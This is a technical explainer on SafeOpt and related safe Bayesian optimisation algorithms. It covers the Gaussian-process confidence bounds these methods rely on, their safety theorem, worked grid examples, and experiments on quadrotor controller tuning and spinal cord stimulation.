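# SafeOpt and the Gaussian-process confidence bounds it relies on

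## Optimising an unknown function without trying an unsafe input

SafeOpt is a family of algorithms for finding the best input of an unknown function when some inputs are too dangerous to try. The algorithms belong to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to the measurements taken so far and uses it to choose the next one. Bayesian optimisation usually needs few measurements, so it suits problems in which each measurement is noisy and is slow, expensive or wears out equipment. It does not by itself avoid harmful inputs. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, added the restriction that the algorithm measures only inputs it can certify as safe, using an uncertainty band around the model's estimate.

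### The problem and two examples

SafeOpt tries to maximise an unknown function f over a set D of possible inputs, which the original algorithm takes to be finite. At step t it picks an input x_t and receives a noisy measurement y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t. Every input it picks, including the first, must satisfy f(x_t) ≥ h, where h is a safety threshold the user fixes in advance. Since f is unknown, so is the set of safe inputs. The user therefore supplies a seed set S0 of a few inputs known to be safe, and the search expands from there. If unsafe inputs separate the overall best input from the seed set, the algorithm may never reach it, so the realistic goal is to find the best input that safe steps can reach.

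The safety requirement applies to the true value f(x), which nobody observes directly. An input with f(x) = h is safe, but under symmetric noise about half of its measurements fall below h. Some papers, including *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022), constrain the noisy measurement instead, and the same experiment can be safe under one version and unsafe under the other.

Controller tuning is the standard engineering example. A controller has a few adjustable numbers, called gains, and running the machine may be the only reliable way to learn how well a setting works. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned two gains of a small commercial quadrotor. In each experiment, they commanded the vehicle to move one metre sideways and scored the next five seconds of flight. The search covered a grid of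 10,000 gain pairs, some of which would certainly have crashed the vehicle, and started from a pair that flew badly but stably. They used the score threshold as a proxy for physical safety, reasoning that an unstable controller scores much worse than a stable one if the flight lasts long enough. The threshold also had to be below the starting controller's score, or the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring pair as safe. In 30 experiments, the algorithm improved the controller and, according to the paper, tried no pair that scored below the threshold.

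The medical example is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after injury. Here x is a pattern of active electrodes, and a bad pattern can hurt the patient or set back rehabilitation. The 2015 SafeOpt paper used recordings of 351 stimulations in injured rats, covering 126 electrode configurations, with muscle activity as f. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), Sui, Zhuang and colleagues tested a variant of the algorithm on a tetraplegic patient, who did 564 gripping trials over ten weeks with a 32-channel electrode. They report that the algorithm sampled no unsafe pattern and that its choices began to outperform the physicians' best pattern after around 400 iterations.

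The flight test and the clinical experiment were each a single search, on one machine and one patient, so neither measures a failure rate. A procedure that went wrong in 20% of searches would still pass such a test 80% of the time.

In the clinic, comfort and benefit are different quantities. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) gives a general formulation for such cases, with an objective and several safety functions, each with its own threshold. Using a single function f as both the objective and the safety function keeps the notation short and still includes the difficulty about uncertainty.

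### Hard safety, constrained optimisation and cautious optimisation

Many optimisation problems have constraints that the search may violate before it settles on an answer. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review covering 110 hardware studies, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) distinguish constrained from safe Bayesian optimisation by which inputs must satisfy the constraints. Suppose an engineer wants a controller that uses little energy and keeps its tracking error under a limit. Without the limit, the best controller would have all gains set to zero, since doing nothing uses the least energy. In constrained optimisation, the search may try controllers that exceed the limit and learn from them, but the controller it returns must comply. In safe optimisation, every controller it tries must comply. Kim and colleagues draw a similar line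 between feasibility constraints, whose violation has no serious consequence, and safety constraints, whose violation breaks equipment or injures someone, and note that an input can satisfy either kind while violating the other.

Some problems fall between these positions because a few unsafe trials are acceptable. Kim and colleagues describe them with a failure budget, the number of unsafe trials after which the search has failed and must stop. A budget of zero gives SafeOpt's problem. The budget depends on the application. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (2024), a paper on an evolutionary search method, notes that medicine usually allows no unsafe trials, whereas an engineer with several identical robots can accept breaking some of them.

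Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that SafeOpt is a poor choice where accidents do little harm. If a robot's crash means only a wasted run, allowing a few crashes permits bolder exploration and often leads to a better controller, and a crash-aware method will exploit that. They also distinguish safe optimisation from "cautious" optimisation, which tries to proceed carefully without excluding violations at all costs. Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, also keep measurements away from critical regions of systems such as combustion engines, but their aim is an accurate model of the system rather than its best setting.

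SafeOpt's safety requirement is hard only up to a failure probability δ, which the user chooses. Its theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no input in the whole run is unsafe. This is much stronger than a guarantee that holds separately at each step, because small risks at many steps add up.

Engineers normally set an algorithm's difficult parameters by trial and error, running it, seeing what goes wrong and adjusting. For a parameter that controls safety, what goes wrong is an unsafe trial, which the algorithm exists to prevent. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that a hard safety requirement leaves no room for a tuning phase, and that the user must fix every quantity in the safety test before the first measurement. If somebody tunes a parameter by trial and error and SafeOpt then runs without accident, the tuning and the run together are a different algorithm, and any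 accidents during tuning count as its failures. Estimating the parameter from data gathered on the real system has the same problem, because somebody had to try each input in that data. A simulator can help, to the extent that it resembles the real machine or patient.

### Gaussian-process regression

SafeOpt models the unknown function f with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A GP is specified by a prior mean, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x'), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x'). The kernel encodes the assumption that similar inputs give similar results. With the common squared exponential and Matérn kernels, the covariance falls as the distance between the two inputs grows. The prior variance k(x, x) measures the uncertainty about f(x) before any measurement.

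After t measurements at inputs x_1, …, x_t, the model has a posterior mean and a posterior variance at every input x:

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here y_t is the vector of the t measured values, k_t(x) is the vector of covariances between x and the inputs already measured, K_t is the t × t matrix of covariances among those inputs, I is the identity matrix and λ is the noise variance the user sets in the model. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its prior value minus an amount that depends on how strongly x is related to the measured inputs.

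With a single measurement, the matrices are plain numbers. In this example, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance λ is 0.01, and the measurement is y = 1 at an input x_1. At x_1 the covariance is 1, so the posterior mean is 1/(1 + 0.01) = 0.990, slightly below the measured value because the measurement might contain noise. The posterior variance is 1 − 1/1.01 = 0.0099, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0995. At another input whose covariance with x_1 is c, the mean is c/1.01 and the variance is 1 − c²/1.01. The table gives a few cases with the band μ ± 2σ, which corresponds to a width factor β of 2. Its distances are for the squared exponential kernel k(x, x') = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length scale.

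| Covariance with x_1 | Distance from x_1 | Mean | Standard deviation | Band with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.0995 | 0.79 to 1.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.46 ℓ | 0.891 | 0.445 | 0.00 to 1.78 |
| 0.45 | 1.26 ℓ | 0.446 | 0.894 | −1.34 to 2.23 |
| 0 | very far | 0 | 1 | −2 to 2 |

If the safety threshold is h = 0, the lower edge of the band stays above it up to a distance of about 0.46 length scales. Doubling ℓ doubles that distance without any new measurements. The search needs a seed set because, where there are no relevant data, the lower edge is at −2 (last row) and no input can be classified as safe.

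The length scale thus determines how far from an input its measurement is informative. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation usually estimates the length scale from the data during the run, although Stenger and colleagues warn that such estimates can be poor when there are few observations. In the quadrotor experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed it beforehand at 0.05 for both gains, on a search range 0.7 wide, because they expected changes of 0.05 to 0.1 to affect performance a lot. They recommend erring towards short length scales and large variances, although the search then needs more experiments.

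In the two formulas, the measured values affect the mean but not the variance. If the measurement at x_1 had been 5 instead of 1, the standard deviation there would still be 0.0995. As long as the kernel and λ stay fixed, surprising data move the band up or down without widening it, so its width does not indicate whether the function is rougher than the kernel implies.

### Two assumptions about the function and the noise

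SafeOpt in its original form also uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on how fast f can change per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L · d(x, x') for all x and x'

If f(x) = 1, the Lipschitz constant L is 2 and the safety threshold h is 0, every input within distance 0.5 of x is safe. L limits how steep f can be, and engineers can sometimes justify this limit from what they know of a machine's sensitivity. The limit involves no probability, but f(x) still has to be estimated from noisy data.

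The regression formulas treat the noise ε_t as normal with variance λ. Safety proofs commonly use the weaker assumption that the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale R, which means that it averages zero and its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Formally, E[exp(νε_t)] ≤ exp(ν²R²/2) for every real number ν, given everything that happened before the measurement. Zero-mean normal noise with standard deviation R satisfies this condition, as does any zero-mean noise that never exceeds R in size. Noise from a sensor that occasionally returns extreme values may not. The model setting λ need not match R, which describes the real noise.

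### GP-UCB, the ordinary use of the band

Long before anyone asked it to certify safety, the band served to steer searches. The best-known rule is GP-UCB (Gaussian-process upper confidence bound), which Srinivas and colleagues published in 2010. At each step it measures the input with the highest upper edge:

x_t = the input in D that maximises μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t σ_{t−1}(x)

The upper confidence bound is high where the estimated value is high and also where the estimate is uncertain, so choosing the input with the highest bound covers both exploitation and exploration. With a suitable schedule for β_t, the average shortfall against the best input goes to zero over time. The method achieves this by trying some inputs early on that give bad outcomes but provide information.

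In the one-measurement example, GP-UCB with β = 2 would next try an input about 1.26 length scales from x_1, where the upper confidence bound peaks at 2.23. The lower bound there is −1.34, and under the model f has about a 31 per cent chance of being below 0. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the quadrotor would likewise have started with both gains at 0.1, where the model was least certain, and that this setting gives an unstable controller. On the rat recordings, Sui and colleagues found in 2015 that GP-UCB broke the safety threshold rather quickly, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable configurations.

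SafeOpt keeps the same band but uses its lower edge to decide which inputs are safe. If the band misses f during a GP-UCB search, the search wastes measurements or settles on a mediocre input, but if f dips below the lower edge during a SafeOpt search, the algorithm can certify a crashing controller or a painful stimulation pattern as safe and then try it. The factor of 2 in the table was chosen for easy arithmetic and doesn't guarantee that the band contains f. Existing proofs obtain a guarantee by assuming a bound on the RKHS norm of f, a measure of its size in a function space that the kernel defines. The question is whether a user can choose β_t before the first measurement, using knowledge they actually have, so that the band contains f at every input and every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

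## How SafeOpt decides what is safe and what to try next

Suppose for now that the user has a width factor β_t for which the band contains f. At each step, SafeOpt must determine which inputs are provably safe given the band, and which of those to measure. Sui and colleagues give the algorithm the finite set D, the GP prior, the Lipschitz constant L, the seed set S0 and the threshold h. Fiedler and colleagues, who restate the algorithm, add a procedure for computing β_t, which the original list leaves implicit. In the formulas below, β_t multiplies the standard deviation directly, whereas Sui and colleagues (2015) write the same factor as the square root of their β_t.

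### The intervals, the three sets and the selection rule

Step t begins with the posterior from the t − 1 measurements made so far. At every input the algorithm forms the interval

Q_t(x) = [μ_{t−1}(x) − β_t σ_{t−1}(x), μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t σ_{t−1}(x)]

and intersects it with what earlier steps left over:

C_t(x) = C_{t−1}(x) ∩ Q_t(x)

Before the first measurement, C_0(x) is [h, ∞) for the seed inputs, since the user vouches for them, and the whole real line for all others. The ends of C_t(x) are the lower and upper bounds that the rest of the algorithm uses, and the distance between them is the width:

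l_t(x) = min C_t(x)

u_t(x) = max C_t(x)

w_t(x) = u_t(x) − l_t(x)

If every Q_t(x) contains f(x), their intersection does too. Intersecting the intervals also ensures that lower bounds never fall and upper bounds never rise, which the convergence proof requires. But a lower bound that is above f(x) at one step stays above it for the rest of the run, however many later measurements contradict it. If a later interval lies entirely below that bound, the intersection is empty, which proves that at least one interval missed f(x). The pseudocode does not handle this case.

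The safe set grows outwards from the previous one:

S_t = all x' in D for which some x in S_{t−1} satisfies l_t(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h

The lower bound l_t(x) is the lowest value f can have at x, and f can drop by at most L · d(x, x') between x and x', so f(x') is at least l_t(x) − L · d(x, x'). If this value is at least h, the algorithm certifies x' as safe. An input is at distance zero from itself, so it stays in the safe set as long as its lower bound is at least h.

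Next the algorithm looks for expanders, the safe inputs whose measurement could allow new inputs to be certified. It repeats the safety test with the upper bound in place of the lower one and counts the uncertified inputs that would pass:

g_t(x) = the number of x' in D outside S_t with u_t(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h

G_t = all x in S_t with g_t(x) > 0

If f(x) turned out to be as high as the band allows, and the algorithm knew it precisely, those g_t(x) inputs would join the safe set. The potential maximisers are the safe inputs that could still be the best one:

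M_t = all x in S_t with u_t(x) ≥ the largest l_t(x') over x' in S_t

An input outside M_t has an upper bound below a value that some other safe input is already known to reach. SafeOpt then measures whichever input in either set has the widest interval:

x_t = the input in G_t ∪ M_t that maximises w_t(x)

SafeOpt has no parameter that weighs expansion against optimisation. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), the widest intervals usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so the rule makes the search explore almost exclusively at first, then alternate between edge and interior once the edge comes close to the threshold. In the paper's quadrotor experiment, the search began with a cluster of measurements around the initial gains, then made a coarse sweep that enlarged the safe set, and finished with a finer search near the best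 gains.

A simpler rule would measure the most uncertain input in the whole safe set, much as Schreiter and colleagues' method does, but it would waste measurements on parts of the function that cannot matter. SafeOpt's rule still wastes some, because its expander test checks whether new inputs could be certified but not whether any of them could be better than the current best. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises a second inefficiency. To learn about an uncertified input x', SafeOpt reduces uncertainty at a safe neighbour x and extrapolates with L, although the GP can be used to determine directly which safe measurement is most informative about x'.

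At any iteration t, the algorithm can return x̂_t, the safe input with the highest lower confidence bound. It can stop once the confidence interval of every input in G_t ∪ M_t is narrower than a tolerance ε. It uses ε only to decide when to stop.

### One step on a grid

This example uses the eleven inputs 0, 0.1, …, 1, with L = 5 and h = 0. Moving one grid step can then lower the function value by at most 0.5. The seed is 0.5, and the table gives the intervals near it after some measurements. All other inputs have wide intervals and don't matter yet.

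| Input | Interval | Width | Uncertified inputs that could join | Expander | Potential maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.3 | none | no | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 and 0.8 | yes | yes |

The lower bound of 0.6 at the middle input certifies both neighbours as safe, because 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 is above the threshold. It doesn't certify inputs two steps away, because 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 is below the threshold. The lower bounds of 0.1 at the neighbours are too small to certify any other inputs, so the safe set is {0.4, 0.5, 0.6}.

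Input 0.4 is an expander because its upper bound of 1.4 leaves 0.9 at input 0.3 and 0.4 at input 0.2, so both could join the safe set. Input 0.5 is not an expander because its upper bound of 0.9 leaves −0.1 two steps away. All three inputs in the safe set are potential maximisers because their upper bounds exceed the set's best lower bound, 0.6. SafeOpt measures at 0.4 because its confidence interval is the widest.

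Suppose the measurement shrinks the interval at 0.4 to [0.7, 1.0]. This implies a lower bound of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 at input 0.3, so 0.3 joins the safe set. Input 0.2 does not, because 0.7 − 1.0 is negative. If the interval at 0.3 is still [−0.3, 1.5], then 0.3 is now an expander, a potential maximiser and the most uncertain of the candidates, so SafeOpt tries it next. Input 0.3 has never been measured and the GP's own lower bound there is below the threshold, so it counts as safe only because of the lower bound at 0.4.

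Now suppose the true value at input 0.4 is 0.3, below the interval from 0.7 to 1.0. A function with L = 5 can drop from 0.3 at input 0.4 to −0.2 at input 0.3, and if it does, SafeOpt tries an unsafe input. The Lipschitz constant is still correct, and the earlier interval at 0.4 and the interval at 0.3 both contain the true values. The only error is in the lower bound of 0.7 at input 0.4, which is too high by 0.4. An error of up to 0.2 would have been harmless here because the certificate had that much slack.

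After the accident, 0.3 remains in the safe set permanently, because the lower bound of 0.7 at 0.4 can never fall. But SafeOpt doesn't keep trying 0.3, because the bad measurement lowers the upper bound there. Once that bound is below 0.5, input 0.3 can neither expand the safe set nor be the best input, so the selection rule skips it.

### What safe steps can reach

To make precise which inputs safe steps can reach from S0, Sui and colleagues define a reachability operator. Imagine that the algorithm has learned f up to an error of ε on a set S. The inputs it could then certify are

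R_ε(S) = S together with all x in D for which some x' in S satisfies f(x') − ε − L · d(x', x) ≥ h

This is SafeOpt's safety test with f(x') − ε in the place of the lower bound. Applying the operator to S0, then to the result, and so on until nothing more joins, gives the set R̄_ε(S0). The benchmark is the best value in it:

f*_ε = the maximum of f(x) over x in R̄_ε(S0)

The error ε cannot be zero, because noisy measurements never reveal f(x) exactly, however often the algorithm repeats them.

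A stretch of safe inputs with mediocre values can block the way to the global maximum just as an unsafe region can. On the grid above, suppose f is 0.8 at both 0.5 and 0.6, 0.4 at 0.7, 0.8 at 0.8, and reaches its maximum of 1.2 at 0.9. All these inputs are safe. The algorithm can certify 0.7 from 0.6. But f could drop by as much as 0.5 over the next step, so its value of 0.4 at 0.7 is too low to certify 0.8. The search therefore ends at 0.7 and never reaches the maximum, even with perfect measurements.

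The barrier in this example depends partly on the user's choices. The function changes by at most 0.4 between neighbouring grid points, so L = 4 would also have been correct, and with ε = 0 it would have let the search cross the barrier. Halving the grid spacing would also have helped, because the Lipschitz bound would then allow a change of at most 0.25 per step. Overestimating the Lipschitz constant does not compromise safety, but it shrinks the benchmark against which the theorem below measures SafeOpt.

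The claim that nothing beyond R̄_ε(S0) can be certified also depends on the algorithm generalising through L alone. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) generalises from the GP posterior instead, so it has to define the reachable set differently, as the inputs safely reachable from the seed under every well-behaved GP.

### The theorem and why it holds

The 2015 theorem makes four assumptions. The function f is Lipschitz continuous with the constant L that the algorithm uses. Its RKHS norm is at most a known number B. The noise has mean zero given everything that happened before, and its size never exceeds a known bound. The seed set is not empty, and every input in it is safe. The user must also set β_t by a schedule that depends on B, δ and the maximum information gain γ_t, the most that t measurements can reveal about the function under the GP model. Berkenkamp and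 colleagues later replaced the bounded noise with sub-Gaussian noise and gave a full proof that follows the original outline and extends it to several safety functions.

Let t* be the smallest positive integer for which

t* / (β_{t*}² γ_{t*}) ≥ C_1 (|R̄_0(S0)| + 1) / ε², with C_1 = 8 / log(1 + 1/λ)

where |R̄_0(S0)| is the number of inputs reachable with perfect knowledge and λ is the noise variance set in the model. Then, for any ε > 0, both of the following hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

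f(x_t) ≥ h for every t ≥ 1

f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t*

The first line is the safety guarantee for the whole run. The second covers the quality of SafeOpt's answer and applies only after t* steps.

With realistic numbers, t* is very large. Suppose λ is 0.01, which makes C_1 about 1.73, and there are 50 reachable inputs and a tolerance ε of 0.1. Even with β fixed at 3 and γ at 10, although both grow with t, the formula gives about 800,000 measurements. The quadrotor search used 30. The user also can't compute t*, because the number of reachable inputs depends on the unknown function f. The user can instead check the stopping condition, that all intervals in G_t ∪ M_t are narrower than ε, which may be met far sooner in practice.

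The proof starts from the event that f(x) lies in C_t(x) at every input x and every step t. The schedule for β_t ensures that this event has probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of the proof is deterministic and applies to every run in which the event occurs, so the two conclusions hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

Safety takes one line. If x' is in S_t, then by definition some x in S_{t−1} certified it, and so

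h ≤ l_t(x) − L · d(x, x') ≤ f(x) − L · d(x, x') ≤ f(x')

The first inequality is the test that the algorithm carried out. The second replaces the computed lower bound l_t(x) with the true value f(x), a step that relies only on the band being valid. The third is the Lipschitz condition. A seed point that is not actually safe invalidates the second step, because its initial interval [h, ∞) would not contain the true value of f there.

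The safety argument does not depend on how SafeOpt chooses among the certified inputs, so any other selection rule, even a random one, would be equally safe with the same sets S_t. The argument also does not use the upper confidence bound. An upper bound that is too low can worsen performance by making SafeOpt discard a useful expander or the best input it has, but only a lower bound that is too high can lead it to an unsafe input.

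For the second conclusion, Berkenkamp and colleagues divide the run into stages during which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage, upper bounds fall and lower bounds rise, so inputs can leave G_t ∪ M_t but none can enter. SafeOpt keeps measuring the widest interval among a dwindling number of candidates. The width at the chosen input is at most 2β_t σ_{t−1}(x_t), and the information gain limits how often σ can be large at inputs the algorithm chooses to measure. For a kernel with prior variance of at most 1, this gives, after n steps of a stage, a widest interval of at most

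√(C_1 β_t² γ_t / n)

As β_t² γ_t grows more slowly than n for a suitable kernel, all the candidates' intervals eventually become narrower than ε.

At that point the safe set must grow if it can. Suppose an uncertified input x is still reachable, meaning that some safe z satisfies f(z) − ε − L · d(z, x) ≥ h. The upper bound at z is at least f(z), so z passes the expander test and is a candidate. Its interval is therefore narrower than ε, so its lower bound is at least f(z) − ε, which is enough to certify x. A stage can end without an expansion only if the safe set already contains all of R̄_ε(S0). As long as the confidence band is valid, the safe set stays within R̄_0(S0), so it can expand at most |R̄_0(S0)| times. Adding one final stage gives the factor |R̄_0(S0)| + 1 in t*.

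In the final stage, the best safe input x* must be a potential maximiser, so its lower bound is within ε of f(x*). SafeOpt returns the input with the highest lower bound, so that input's true value is at least f(x*) − ε.

The theorem covers only the function the user specified, and the machine may fail in other ways. In their 2016 experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a nonlinear quadrotor controller, scoring it by its tracking error over a one-metre move. When a threshold on that score was the only safety condition, the region certified as safe grew to include aggressive settings that amplify sensor noise, and the researchers aborted the run after a serious crash. They then added a second safety condition, which limited angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, and the search stopped expanding before it violated either condition.

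### Certifying an input from its own lower bound

The GP produces a lower bound at every input in D, including inputs outside the safe set, and the safety test above makes no use of those. Sui and colleagues point out that a small change would. The algorithm certifies x' if either route succeeds:

max{ l_t(x) − L · d(x, x'), l_t(x') } ≥ h for some x in S_{t−1}

They report a variant of the theorem for this rule, in which |D| takes the place of |R̄_0(S0)| + 1. The weaker constant makes sense, because direct certification can add inputs that no chain of Lipschitz steps would reach, and only the size of the whole grid then limits the number of expansions. They also remark that in practice one can set L = ∞, which disables the Lipschitz route and leaves

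S_t = S0 together with all x in D with l_t(x) ≥ h

Berkenkamp and colleagues adopted this version for the quadrotor in 2015, arguing that L was one more parameter to tune. In their 2016 paper, they add that a wrong L makes the algorithm either too cautious or unsafe, and that the kernel already expresses a smoothness assumption that users find easier to specify. Without L, the expander test needs a new definition. They add an artificial noise-free measurement of u_t(x) at x, recompute the GP, and count how many uncertified inputs now have a lower bound above h. This takes a lot of computation because each safe input requires a new matrix inverse. They reduce the work by looking only for the most uncertain expander, since the selection rule needs no other.

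Which of the two routes reaches farther depends on L. In the one-measurement example of the previous section, direct certification reaches 0.46 length scales from the measured input. The lower bound at that input was 0.79, so the Lipschitz route reaches a distance of 0.79/L, which is farther if L is below about 1.7 per length scale. A function with an RKHS norm of at most 2 under this kernel has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 per length scale. With L = 2, the Lipschitz route reaches 0.40 length scales, slightly less than direct certification. It reaches farther if the engineer has another source for L, such as a sensitivity analysis of the machine, that gives a value below about 1.7.

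Setting L = ∞ preserves safety and shortens the proof to h ≤ l_t(x) ≤ f(x) for every certified x outside the seed set. But this GP-only variant loses, among other things, the guarantee of full exploration. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the variant is safe but describe full exploration as difficult to prove. I expect the artificial measurement is part of the difficulty, because it shows what one optimistic result could certify, while the original argument needs every reachable input to have an expander next to it.

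The variant also gives up the Lipschitz bound, which is knowledge that does not come from the GP. Under the Lipschitz rule, the safe set grows only by short steps from inputs already in it. Direct certification adds any input in D as soon as its own lower bound reaches h, even if it is far from every measurement. This lets the search cross a gap of uncertified inputs, which is an advantage if the band is valid. But if the band is wrong somewhere in D, there are more places where the algorithm could certify an unsafe input. Fiedler and colleagues keep the Lipschitz rule, arguing that an algorithm should use a Lipschitz bound if one is known.

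### The original experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB and with a heuristic they call SAFE-UCB. SAFE-UCB uses SafeOpt's safe set but measures whichever input in that set has the highest upper confidence bound. The same safety argument therefore applies to both, and comparing them tests only the selection rule. The paper does not report its exact settings, but Fiedler and colleagues infer from the descriptions that the confidence band had some heuristic width instead of the one in the theorem.

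The first experiment used artificial functions that matched the model perfectly. The researchers drew 100 random functions from a GP with a squared exponential kernel, on a 50 × 50 grid over the unit square, and started from 100 random safe seeds for each function. Every run lasted 100 steps. They estimated L from the gradients of several functions drawn from the same GP. They measured success by the gap between f*_0, the best value reachable with perfect knowledge, and the best value the run had sampled so far.

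SafeOpt had a smaller gap than SAFE-UCB on average. SAFE-UCB sometimes got stuck because it neglected inputs at the edge of the safe set whose values were only slightly above the threshold. On the earlier small grid, suppose the upper bound at 0.6 is 0.8 and the true value at 0.5 is 0.85. Input 0.6 is an expander, but the upper bound at 0.5 is always higher, so SAFE-UCB never measures 0.6 again. GP-UCB found values better than f*_0 because it could cross unsafe regions, and some of its samples were unsafe. The paper describes samples below the threshold as very unlikely for SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB, but gives no rate to compare with δ.

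The second experiment used film ratings from the MovieLens-100k dataset, in which 943 people rated some of 1,682 films. The inputs were films, f was one person's rating, and an unsafe input was a film the person rated below the average of all ratings. The researchers used a group of training users to compute 20 numerical features for each film and a normal distribution over users' tastes. For a new user, this amounts to a GP with a linear kernel, under which two films are related if their features are similar. Each algorithm ran for 300 steps and could recommend only films the user had rated.

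For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Over all test users, GP-UCB recommended a film below the threshold considerably sooner than SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB, which very rarely did so. SafeOpt explored slightly more films than SAFE-UCB. All three methods found a top-rated film quickly because ratings take only five values, so this experiment is a weak test of how well they optimise.

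In the third experiment, the inputs were the electrode configurations from the rat recordings, each described by four numbers for the positions of the cathode and anode. SAFE-UCB and SafeOpt both explored a large part of the reachable set, and their average muscle responses were very similar and clearly higher than GP-UCB's. The researchers had fitted the kernel, with a separate length scale for each of the four numbers, to the same recordings, but a clinician starting with a new patient would have no such recordings.

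## Later algorithms built on the same safety test

SafeOpt's safety proof does not depend on which certified input the algorithm tries next. Researchers can therefore change the selection rule without proving safety again, and most later algorithms do this to reduce the number of measurements. Others add safety functions or allow the algorithm to stop a trial that is going wrong. In all of them, safety still depends on a lower confidence bound exceeding a threshold, so they can be unsafe if the confidence bounds do not contain the true function.

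### SafeOpt-MC: separate safety functions

The quadrotor that crashed while SafeOpt was certifying its tracking error had been tuned with the wrong safety function. Berkenkamp and colleagues responded in 2016 with SafeOpt-MC, where MC stands for multiple constraints. It has an objective f and safety functions q_1, …, q_m, each with its own threshold h_i, and every experiment returns a noisy measurement of all of them. With l_t^i, u_t^i and w_t^i for the lower bound, upper bound and width of the interval for function i, the safe set becomes

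S_t = all x' in D such that, for every i, some x in S_{t−1} satisfies l_t^i(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h_i

The certifying input x may differ from one safety function to the next. Potential maximisers now depend on the bounds for f, and expanders on the bounds for the safety functions. The algorithm measures the candidate with the widest interval for any function:

x_t = the input in G_t ∪ M_t that maximises the largest w_t^i(x) over f and all the q_i

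This rule compares quantities in different units. Switching an angular velocity from radians to degrees per second makes its intervals 57 times wider, so that function would determine almost every measurement. The choice of units affects efficiency but not safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or scaling the widths by each function's prior variance.

The safety theorem treats f and the safety functions as a single function of the input and an index i, and assumes that this function has an RKHS norm of at most B. If the model treats the functions as unrelated, their squared norms add, so an objective and two safety functions, each with a norm of 2, require B = √12, about 3.5. The theorem also assumes sub-Gaussian noise, a valid Lipschitz constant, and seed inputs that satisfy every constraint.

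The version that flew on the quadrotor omits L and certifies each input from its own lower bounds, as the previous section described. It also stops intersecting each interval with earlier ones:

S_t = S0 together with all x in D with μ_{t−1}^i(x) − β_t σ_{t−1}^i(x) ≥ h_i for every i

In the practical version, lower bounds can therefore fall again, and an input outside the seed set is no longer certified as safe if new measurements push its lower bound below the safety threshold. This lets the algorithm correct a lower bound that was too high, though possibly only after an unsafe trial has revealed the error. Its safety theorem doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, but it still requires the norm bound and the assumptions about noise and seeds.

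In one experiment, the quadrotor flew a circle with a radius of one metre at 1 m/s. Berkenkamp and colleagues required a root-mean-square tracking error of at most 0.2 m and an angular velocity of at most 0.5 radians per second. They then treated the speed as a context, an extra input to the GP that the search does not optimise. At each step they chose the highest speed for which the model already certified some controller setting as safe, and they gradually raised the speed to 1.8 m/s. Above that speed, the quadrotor could not meet the tracking requirement. The best settings at 1.8 m/s were less aggressive than those at 1 m/s. They report that the search tried only safe settings.

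The theorem for contexts also assumes that every context the algorithm encounters has at least one input already certified as safe. The researchers could ensure this when the context was speed, because they chose the speed themselves. Nobody chooses the weather or battery level, so with these the algorithm may encounter a context with an empty safe set, and it must then stop and request help from an expert.

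### StageOpt: expansion first, optimisation second

Rescaling makes intervals for different functions comparable, but it gives no reason why a wide interval for grip strength should compete with a wide interval for comfort. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2018 for such problems, separates the two tasks. It keeps SafeOpt-MC's safety test, with a separate Lipschitz constant L_i for each safety function, and uses two selection rules in succession:

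Stage one: x_t = the expander in G_t with the widest interval for any safety function

Stage two: x_t = the input in S_t that maximises μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t σ_{t−1}(x) for the objective f

Stage one ends when the confidence intervals of all expanders are narrower than a tolerance ε. Stage two runs GP-UCB within the safe set, though any other optimiser could replace it. In a clinic, stage one needs only the patient's reports of comfort, and stage two can use preferences between two stimulations if the patient cannot give a numerical score. The algorithm no longer compares the objective with the safety functions, but it still compares the safety functions with one another.

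StageOpt also has a stricter expander test than SafeOpt-MC. It counts an uncertified input only if an optimistic measurement could show that all the constraints are satisfied there. SafeOpt-MC counts the input if the measurement could show this for just one constraint, even if another constraint clearly rules the input out.

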